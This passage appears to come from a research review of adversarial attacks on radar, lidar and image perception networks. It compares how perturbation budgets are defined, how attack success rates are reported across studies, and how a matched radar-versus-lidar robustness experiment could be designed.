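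For a spectrogram, g could measure the distance between the altered spectrogram and the nearest one that an actual signal could produce. For a car's points, g could measure how far their velocities deviate from those of a rigid body. In both cases, measurement error would determine the tolerance b. These conditions exclude changes that no scene could cause and that a simple check would reveal.

These conditions make the attack harder to compute. Nishad and colleagues assign each condition a multiplier and a penalty, which both increase while the attack violates that condition. Their method alternates between updating these values and updating δ. It raised the success rate by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points over the best earlier method on each data set, so a low success rate under constraints may result from a weak search. The method requires g to be differentiable, so it doesn't directly handle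 detection thresholds or whole-number counts.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes took a rougher approach for Wi-Fi. After each attack step they:

1. blend the perturbation across neighbouring frequencies, as echoes in a room would
2. smooth it over time, because people move slowly compared with the sampling rate
3. mix it across the antennas according to the correlations in the clean data
4. shrink it if its energy exceeds the limit

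A penalty also keeps the altered recordings statistically similar to the originals. With these constraints, the average white-box success rate for activity recognition fell from 53.5% to 27.1% on the laboratory data and from 75.4% to 19.3% on the other set. Universal perturbations lost a similar share of their success. The result is from Wi-Fi, but it suggests that attacks on radar data without such constraints may also look much more effective than realistic attacks.

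The smoothing makes a perturbation resemble plausible interference but doesn't guarantee that any transmitter could produce it. The search may also have missed stronger perturbations. When the task was to identify people in homes and offices, adding the constraints raised the attack's average success rate from 2.2% to 5.4%. Every perturbation that meets the constraints also meets the energy limit, so a thorough search using only the energy limit should succeed at least as often. The difference may be due to chance at such low rates, but it is a reason not to treat either figure as the highest success rate possible.

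A perturbation budget needs a limit on size even if it also requires the perturbed input to be valid radar data. Without one, an attacker could replace the input with a recording of an empty road, which is valid data, but the swap wouldn't reveal any weakness in the network.

Validity still matters because it can help an attack survive filtering. Coda and colleagues' universal attack on speech commands uses mainly the frequencies in the original data, and it succeeded at least 32% of the time at every setting of a low-pass filter. The success rate of attacks without this restriction fell from 40% to below 20% when the filter removed everything above 500 Hz.

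### Limits on what a transmitter could emit

For an attacker who uses radio waves, the budget belongs at the attacker's antenna:

x′ = x + H(u), with the power of u at most P_max

Here u is the transmitted signal, and H describes how it reaches the radar and passes through the receiver. Limits on bandwidth and timing also apply to u. This rule is based on the equipment an attacker could own, and it excludes changes that no single transmission could cause.

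It permits very large perturbations. An echo spreads out on the way to the car and again on the way back, whereas the attacker's signal makes only one trip. If the attacker's transmitter is as powerful as the radar and stands at the same distance as the car, its signal arrives stronger than the car's echo by a factor of

4πR² / A

where R is the distance and A the car's radar cross-section. At 30 metres and 10 square metres, the factor is about 1,100, or 30 dB. Such an attacker doesn't need an imperceptible change. The hard part is to match the radar's chirps closely enough. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, present an attack that estimates an unknown radar's settings while it operates and can then add, remove or move objects in its point cloud.

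H is also difficult to model. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes point out that a receiver's automatic gain control and synchronisation aren't differentiable, so they attack the processed data instead. A budget defined at the transmitter may therefore be the most realistic but of little use for a gradient-based attack.

### Two small examples

An example patch of a range-Doppler map has three range cells and three velocity cells. The middle row holds a car's echo, with amplitudes of 0.2, 1 and 0.2. The other six cells hold noise with an amplitude of 0.001. A "dimming" attack weakens the car's three cells by 5%. A "ghost" attack raises the middle cell of the top row from 0.001 to 0.03. The detection threshold is 12 dB above the noise.

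| Rule | Dimming | Ghost | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, linear amplitude | 0.050 | 0.029 | Ghost |
| L∞, logarithmic map spanning 60 dB | 0.007 | 0.49 | Dimming |
| Energy relative to the patch | −26 dB | −31 dB | Ghost |
| Largest change in units of noise | 50 | 29 | Ghost |
| New detections | 0 | 1 | Dimming |
| Could an echo cause it? | Yes | No | Dimming |

An ε of 8/255 (0.031) allows the ghost but not the dimming on the linear map, and the dimming but not the ghost on the logarithmic map. The two noise-based rules also give different results. Dimming changes a cell by 50 times the noise amplitude, but the car is still clearly detected at almost the same strength. The ghost fails the last test because this radar spreads every echo into the neighbouring velocity cells. A real echo of 0.03 would put about 0.006 into each neighbour, but those cells in the patch are still at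 0.001.

The point cloud example uses five points on a car driving at 10 metres per second along the radar's axis. The points lie at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees from that axis, so their radial velocities fall from 10.00 to 9.85 metres per second. The first attack lowers all five velocities by 3%. The second lowers only the middle one, by 0.5 metres per second. Each velocity cell is 0.1 metres per second wide.

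| Rule | All five by 3% | One by 0.5 m/s | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, in velocity cells | 3 | 5 | All five |
| L2 norm of the velocity changes | 0.67 m/s | 0.50 m/s | One |
| Number of altered points | 5 | 1 | One |
| Largest deviation from a rigid body | 0 | 0.40 m/s | All five |
| Points added or deleted | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The deviation in the second attack is 0.40 rather than 0.50 because the altered point pulls the fitted curve slightly towards itself. A distance computed from positions alone, such as the Chamfer distance, would be zero for both attacks.

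### Testing a network and modelling an attacker

These rankings are all correct, because the rules answer different questions. People testing a network want to know how small a change can cause an error without changing the correct answer, while people modelling an attacker want to know what someone with given access and equipment could achieve.

For the first purpose, the best default is a limit in units of noise for dense maps and in units of measurement error for points. Both relate the budget to the differences between recordings of the same scene, which are a better basis for calling a change small than how it looks on a screen. Norms on the network's input work equally well if the paper gives the scaling needed to convert them. An energy ratio, combined with a limit on single cells, is useful for comparing processing stages. Testers should run the attack both with and without validity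 conditions. An error on impossible data still shows how the network behaves near real data, but it matters less for a system that will never receive such data.

For the second purpose, a small norm is often unjustified. An attacker inside the data path can make any change that passes the checks between the radar and the network, so the budget should be a list of those checks, and without any checks the perturbation has no limit. The checks can take the same form as the conditions of Nishad and colleagues, with g as the monitored quantities and b as the alarm levels.

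An attacker with a transmitter has limited power, bandwidth, control over timing, and knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the usual white-box attack: the attacker knows the exact input, can add each element of the perturbation to the matching element of the signal, and knows the network. An attacker transmitting from outside the car would normally meet none of them. Universal perturbations, random time shifts and substitute networks relax the three assumptions respectively, but ε does not account for any of them.

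The digital attack result from Gopalakrishnan and Hailes is better read as evidence of how sensitive the network is within the stated budget than as a strict upper bound on the disruption a transmitter could cause, as they describe it. It would be an upper bound only if the budget included every change a transmitter could make and the search always found the worst one. But a nearby transmitter can exceed an energy limit, and a gradient search can miss a successful perturbation.

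### What papers should report

Most of the gaps in the first table would take only a few sentences to fill. A paper on digital radar attacks should:

- State which data the attack changes and give the full conversion to the network's input, including the reference level for decibels, any clipping and the size of the grid.
- Convert the limit into physical units, for example "1.9 dB per cell" or "0.3 metres per second", and give the level of the noise floor.
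- Report success at several budgets, up to one at which nearly every attempt succeeds, with random noise of the same size for comparison. Coda and colleagues vary the signal-to-perturbation ratio in this way, and their attack on speech commands exceeds 20% white-box success at every ratio below 14 dB.
- Count a success only if the network classified the original correctly, as Coda and colleagues do, and only if the altered data meet all the conditions after rounding.
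- Include failed attempts when summarising the size of successful perturbations. If only 35% of attempts succeed, the median over all attempts is larger than the largest change tried, however small the successful changes were.
- For point clouds, list the changes to each attribute separately, and give the number of points added and deleted beside the original number.

If the average power of the network's input were also given for the spectrogram experiment, readers could convert the limit of 0.1 into decibels relative to the signal, which would resolve most of the uncertainty.

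## Attack success on radar, image and lidar networks

Comparing attack success rates is the obvious way to test whether radar networks are unusually easy to fool. The table lists the gradient-based digital attacks on radar networks for which figures exist. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Attack | Input and task | Classes | Accuracy before | White-box result | Transfer result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
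| Ozbulak and colleagues | Range-Doppler frames, gestures | 6 | 67–74% | 84–100% success, targeted | 11–79% success |
| Yang, Zhao and Yan | Doppler samples, patient activity | 4 | 92% | Accuracy falls to 42% | – |
| Czerkawski and colleagues | Complex spectrograms, activities | 6 | 86% and 89% | Accuracy falls to 0% | Accuracy falls to 39% and 41% |
| Czerkawski and colleagues | Cadence-velocity diagrams, activities | 6 | 88% and 85% | Accuracy falls to 58% and 27% | Accuracy falls to 85% and 79% |
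| Yang and Yang | Spectrogram images, identity from gait | 6 | At least 95% | 97–100% success, targeted | About 25% success |
| Xie and colleagues | Heatmaps and voxel counts, activities | 5 (voxels) | – | Over 90% success, targeted; average includes black-box attacks | Included in the same average |
| Valtl and Issakov | Raw samples, gestures | 8 (implied) | 97% | Accuracy falls to 16.5%, universal; attacker's knowledge not given in the abstract | – |
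| Guesmi and Alouani | Ultra-wideband echoes, road users | 4 | 99.3% | 87–93% success | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Spectrogram images, simulated waveforms | 3 | – | 100% success | 61–63% success |
| Xing and colleagues | Complex samples, simulated interference | 10 | At least 98% | 85% success | 67% success |

Hadad and colleagues' attack on radar point clouds is not in the table because the paper's abstract gives no numbers. The table is short partly because much of the research after the first Doppler attack turned to Wi-Fi sensing, as Han and colleagues note.

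The results columns mix two measures. A targeted success rate counts only one chosen wrong answer, while accuracy under attack also reflects inputs that the network would have got wrong anyway. Dividing the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy removes most of the effect of those inputs, provided the attack corrects few of them. By this measure, Valtl and Issakov's patch reduces the network's correct answers by 83%, and the white-box attack by Yang, Zhao and Yan reduces them by 54%. The attack budgets differ, so these two figures don't show which network is weaker.

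### Image classifiers

The image results given earlier are from 2014 (89.4% of digits misclassified without a defence) and 2017 (46% accuracy on small photographs after adversarial training), and they don't represent current image networks. The 2017 result is still useful here because the size of the perturbation is known. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or 0.031 of its range.

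The best adversarially trained spectrogram network of Czerkawski and colleagues kept 40% accuracy. Their perturbation limit of 0.1 cannot be compared with 8/255 without knowing how the spectrograms were scaled, so the closeness of 40% to 46% is not evidence of similar robustness.

### Lidar detectors and 3D shapes

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces much denser point clouds than radar. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attacked four lidar detectors. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D divide the scene into voxels, while PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt divide it into vertical columns.

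Three of the attacks move, add or remove points to lower the detector's confidence in its boxes. The fourth changes the points to suppress the internal features that contribute most to detection and amplify the others. All four are white-box attacks. The fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box search that keeps the altered points close together.

The table gives the percentage of average precision that each detector lost on nuScenes. The first number is for cars and the second for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

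| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Feature attack | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 66 / 86 | 4 / 22 | 15 / 32 | 17 / 42 | 0 / 1 |
| FocalFormer3D | 39 / 82 | 8 / 32 | 21 / 35 | 18 / 30 | 0 / 3 |
| PillarNeSt | 20 / 39 | 32 / 55 | 25 / 41 | 8 / 19 | 0 / 0 |
| PointPillars | 10 / 24 | 85 / 37 | 26 / 18 | 9 / 26 | 0 / 1 |

For cars, PointPillars is the most robust of the four lidar detectors when the attacker moves points and by far the least robust when the attacker adds them. CenterPoint shows the opposite pattern. Because the ranking changes with the type of edit, a single number can't summarize lidar's robustness in a comparison with radar.

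Chandorkar and colleagues also report success rates, which they count more strictly than many studies do. They exclude objects that the detector had already missed, and count an attack as successful if it changes the class or pushes the confidence below 0.15. Averaged over the detectors, moving points succeeded 70% of the time and the other three white-box attacks 48% to 50%. They conclude from the last column of the table that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks in general. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because they tested only one search method and no perturbations transferred from other detectors.

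*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022), an earlier benchmark that also covered transfer, tested eight detectors on the driving data sets KITTI and Waymo. Moving points was generally the strongest of its three attacks, as it was for the voxel detectors in the 2026 study. In one example, moving each point by at most 10 cm created false boxes and hid real objects. Voxel detectors withstood this attack better than detectors that read points directly. The two benchmarks seem to disagree about PointPillars, which groups points into columns. Zhang and colleagues found that the way it combines local features makes it more vulnerable to moved points, but in the 2026 study it withstood them best.

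Shi reports that an untargeted attack on single shapes succeeds 93.5% of the time against PointNet after moving 36 of 1,024 points. The shapes are computer-designed models from 40 classes, not lidar scans. A generator network, trained using the attacked classifier's output, moves the points in 0.03 seconds per shape.

The new attack moves few points, but it moves them farther than an older attack that moved 38 points and succeeded 89.4% of the time in the same tests. The Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, averaged 0.095 for the new attack and 0.020 for the older one. The results table labels these distances as metres, but Shi scaled every shape to fit a sphere of radius 1. On a car 4.5 metres long, 0.095 would be about 21 cm.

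The larger movement helps the attacker because the points form small structures instead of isolated outliers. When Shi added a filter that deletes outliers, the new attack still succeeded 81.4% of the time, while the older one's success rate fell to 13.8%. So even for one network and one data set, the ranking of attacks depends on whether they are compared by number of points, by distance or with a filter in place.

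These attacks are all digital. Physical attacks need a separate comparison because they are limited by the size, shape and placement of an object. *TileMask* reports 93% success against radar detectors using objects placed on a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues report that other researchers misled lidar detectors with objects on car roofs, and that this worked partly because the training data contained nothing similar. Training on more varied data reduced the effect.

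### Why a success rate near 100% says little

Rates of around 90% or more occur in all three fields against undefended classifiers. To see why they are uninformative, write r(x) for the size of the smallest change that makes the network err on input x. A perfect attack with budget ε succeeds on every input for which r(x) is at most ε:

success(ε) = share of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε

This share never falls as ε grows, and it is 100% once ε exceeds the largest r(x). The budget at which it passes 50% is the median smallest perturbation. Real attacks sometimes fail to find the smallest perturbation, so a measured curve lies on or below the true one.

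In the gesture experiment, white-box BIM succeeded every time against both the 3D-CNN and the ResNeXt, but its perturbations were much larger for the 3D-CNN (median L2 norm 0.79) than for the ResNeXt (0.19). Their size also varied widely between recordings. For the 3D-CNN, the interquartile range was 0.72, nearly as large as the median. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't search for the smallest perturbation with which BIM could succeed, so these medians are upper estimates of the median size needed.

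Spread over 504,000 cells, the 3D-CNN's 0.79 is about 0.0011 per cell, 28 times less than the image convention of 8/255. Input size alone could account for a difference of this kind, because an attacker with more cells can use a smaller change in each, as the weighted-sum example showed. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 values. If the average weight per cell were the same, the radar input would need a change 164 times smaller per cell to shift the score equally. The real ratio depends on the weights that training produces, so this calculation doesn't show that radar is more robust.

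A low success rate can mislead too, if the attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues explain how this happens with voxel detectors. Many of them start by averaging the N points in a voxel:

f = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

The gradient of the loss with respect to each point is then the gradient with respect to f, divided by N. This gradient is the same for every point in the voxel, so the attack shifts them all in the same direction and can't change their arrangement.

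In their transfer tests against voxel detectors, perturbations computed on a network for a different task worked significantly better than perturbations computed on the detector itself. An attacker who knows the weights can also use the transferred perturbation, so the strongest white-box attack is at least as strong as any transfer attack with the same perturbation budget. The direct attack must therefore have missed successful perturbations, which accounts for at least part of the voxel detectors' apparent robustness. Radar points can be grouped into the same kinds of voxels, so attacks on radar detectors could have the same problem.

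### Transfer across sensors

Transfer rates are less likely to saturate, but they depend heavily on which networks the experimenter picks. *PointCAT* (2022) reports that attacks on point clouds often transfer less well than attacks on images, and attributes this to the large differences between point cloud networks. Yang and Yang's radar results fit that explanation, even though their input is an image. Perturbations from one image classifier worked far more often on a closely related classifier than on networks designed for radar.

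The attack method also affects transfer. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) found that perturbations from a plain gradient attack on point clouds transferred poorly, and that accumulating the gradient over successive steps improved transfer significantly. In the radar table, the attacks by Ma and colleagues and by Xing and colleagues accumulate gradients, and both transfer more than 60% of the time. These results are only weak support, because both attacks are untargeted and use simulated signals, and many of Ma and colleagues' target networks may have produced the same output for every altered input.

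In the lidar benchmark, perturbations computed on PointRCNN and 3DSSD, two easily fooled detectors that read points directly, also disrupted the other detectors well. Perturbations computed on a different data set were rarely more effective than those computed on the same one. Similarity between networks, the attack method and common training data could explain all of these findings, even if the sensor itself has no effect on transfer.

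### Proposed causes of a difference

Radar networks could be more or less fragile than image or lidar networks for several reasons, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of any of them.

Czerkawski and colleagues trained on only 876 recordings and attributed their networks' vulnerability to overfitting, but they didn't vary the number of recordings. Adding time-shifted copies to the training data left accuracy under PGD at 4% and 0%, which suggests that more variety of that kind doesn't help much. A large data set doesn't guarantee robustness either. On Waymo, one of the largest public sets of driving data, an attack that moved points reduced FocalFormer3D's average precision for cars by 88.5%. These comparisons weaken the claim that small data sets are the main cause of vulnerability, but they don't rule out a contribution, because the tasks and networks differ.

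The radar classifiers in the table have 3 to 10 classes, compared with 40 for the 3D shapes. Having fewer classes should make targeted attacks easier and untargeted attacks harder, because an untargeted attack has fewer wrong classes to reach.

The Wi-Fi experiments by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes show how much the task can affect attack success when the sensor and perturbation budget stay the same. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, their universal perturbations succeeded against activity recognition 45% of the time on laboratory recordings and 46% on recordings from homes and offices. Against networks that identify people, the rates were 0.4% and 5.5%. All these rates are averages over attacks with and without physical constraints. The difference between tasks is larger than many of the differences between rows of the radar table. But the two tasks use different recordings and depend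 on different features of the signal, so the number of classes may not explain the difference.

**Large dynamic range.** A radar map can contain echoes a million times stronger in power than its noise. The comparison of linear and logarithmic maps showed that whether this helps an attacker depends on the scaling and the perturbation budget. The experiment with cadence-velocity diagrams comes closest to testing the effect of representation, because it kept the recordings, the training and the two architectures the same. However, it changed far more than the dynamic range, and the attacker may have been stronger in one case than in the other.

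When an object has few points, each one matters more, but the attacker also has fewer numbers to change. The best evidence on this comes from lidar. Chandorkar and colleagues call density and robustness "largely orthogonal", meaning that denser clouds aren't generally safer. They compared nuScenes, recorded with a 32-beam lidar, with Waymo, recorded with 64 beams. The table shows how much average precision for cars fell when the attacker moved points.

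| Detector | nuScenes, 32 beams | Waymo, 64 beams |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5% | 91.0% |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9% | 88.5% |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| PointPillars | 10.0% | 9.4% |

The voxel detectors did much worse on the denser data, while the column-based ones hardly changed. This is evidence against a simple rule that density protects a network. But the data sets also differ in their sensors, streets and annotations, and Chandorkar and colleagues trained PillarNeSt from scratch on Waymo but used its developers' weights on nuScenes.

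Within each data set, most combinations of detector and attack became less successful as the number of points on an object grew. A few showed no effect of density, and four became more successful. The point counts are hard to interpret because Chandorkar and colleagues took them after the attack, so an object might have many points because it was close to the lidar or because the attacker had added them.

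Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which usually return fewer points than cars, had larger losses in 14 of the 16 white-box comparisons on nuScenes. Having fewer points may make them more vulnerable, but the cause may also be their smaller size and simpler shapes, the explanation Chandorkar and colleagues favour.

Radial velocity could help either the attacker or the network. If the attacker can change it freely, they have more inputs that can push the score in the wrong direction. If they can't change it, or must keep it consistent with the object's movement, the network keeps evidence that an attack on positions doesn't alter. Hadad and colleagues built radar-specific features into their classifier, but their abstract doesn't report a comparison with a version without them. No other study seems to have attacked the same radar network with and without velocity.

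Differences between networks could also be a cause, so any comparison of sensors has to rule them out. The four lidar detectors were tested on the same scenes, yet their losses for cars ranged from 4% to 85% when the attacker added points. A study that used unrelated networks for radar and lidar could find a difference that large even if the sensors had no effect.

### Attacks on cameras and radars in the same scenes

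No published study seems to have used gradients to attack both radar networks and camera or lidar networks on the same scenes with matched budgets. In the closest study, from October 2026, Zhou and colleagues altered either the camera images or the radar points given to networks that use both. Altering the images harmed object detection far more than altering the radar points, which had little effect.

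At the strongest setting tested, seven of eight kinds of blur and optical distortion lowered RADIANT's mean average precision from 0.363 to between 0.270 and 0.272, and the eighth lowered it to 0.285. CRN's lowest score was 0.353, down from 0.473. Both detectors kept about three quarters of their original score even under the worst distortion tested.

This is probably because nuScenes has six cameras and Zhou and colleagues altered only the front one. Once that camera's image is useless, more blur can't lower the score further, and the remaining score may come mostly from the other five. If so, the experiment understates how much these detectors depend on their cameras. It is also an example of saturation, since beyond a certain attack strength the result depends on how much of the input is altered.

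The contrast was greater for networks that estimate distances. In one such network, the strongest vertical blur increased the average error about fivefold, while a 200% error in the radar distances increased it by 13%.

These results do not show that image networks are easier to attack than radar networks. A blur and a distance error cannot be measured on a common scale, and neither attack was optimized to do the most damage for its size. The tested networks were also designed to rely mainly on the camera, so a system designed around radar might give the opposite result.

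### A matched experiment

The recordings for a first test may already exist. Ozbulak and colleagues report that a synchronised colour camera also recorded the nine people as they performed their gestures for the radar. An experimenter with access to the video could train the same type of 3D-CNN on each sensor's data, with the same people in the training and test sets. Both networks would then classify the same movements into the same six classes. The experimenter should attack only recordings that both networks classify correctly, so that differences in ordinary accuracy do not distort the result.

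For points, nuScenes provides synchronised radar, lidar and camera data. An experimenter could cut out the radar and lidar points of the same cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and train a PointNet classifier on each set. Further versions of the experiment could then test the proposed causes one at a time:

| Cause | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse points | Lidar clouds, complete or thinned to the radar's number of points | Objects, network and limit per point |
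| Velocity | Radar points with or without radial velocity | Objects, network and limits on the other attributes |
| Small data sets | Training on 10%, 30% or 100% of the objects | Test objects, network and budget |
| Few classes | The number of classes the network must distinguish | Test objects, training examples per class and budget |
| Dynamic range | Linear or logarithmic maps as the network's input | Raw samples, where the attacker makes the changes |

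The last comparison needs a data set with raw samples, which nuScenes lacks. Changing the raw samples gives the attacker the same physical power whichever scale the network's input uses.

The hardest part is choosing the unit for the perturbation budget, because the unit can change which network looks more robust. Suppose a lidar locates points to within 2 cm and a radar to within 20 cm, and that the lidar network errs once its points have moved 10 cm and the radar network once its points have moved 30 cm. Measured in centimetres, the radar network is three times harder to fool. Measured in multiples of each sensor's error, the radar network fails at 1.5 and the lidar network at 5, so the radar network is more than three times easier to fool. Centimetres are useful to a reader who knows how far an attacker can shift a point, while multiples of sensor error help show whether ordinary errors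 could hide the change. The experiment should report both, and if they disagree, neither sensor is more robust overall.

For each object i, the attack would search for the smallest successful change to the radar data and to the lidar data. The result for that object is

qᵢ = ln(rᵢ,radar / rᵢ,lidar)

with both changes in the same unit. A positive value means that the radar network needed the larger change. Taking the ratio for each object separately keeps a few unusually difficult objects on one side from deciding the outcome. The median of qᵢ also remains usable when some attacks fail at the largest budget, as long as the failures are few enough. Because successive frames show nearly the same scene, the margin of error should come from resampling whole scenes, and the experimenter should repeat everything with several independently trained networks.

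Finally, the experimenter should check that the attacks are strong enough by starting each white-box attack from several random points and by trying perturbations transferred from other networks. If a transferred perturbation succeeds with a smaller change than the direct attack found, the direct attack is too weak, and the network's apparent robustness can't be trusted until it has been tested with a stronger attack.
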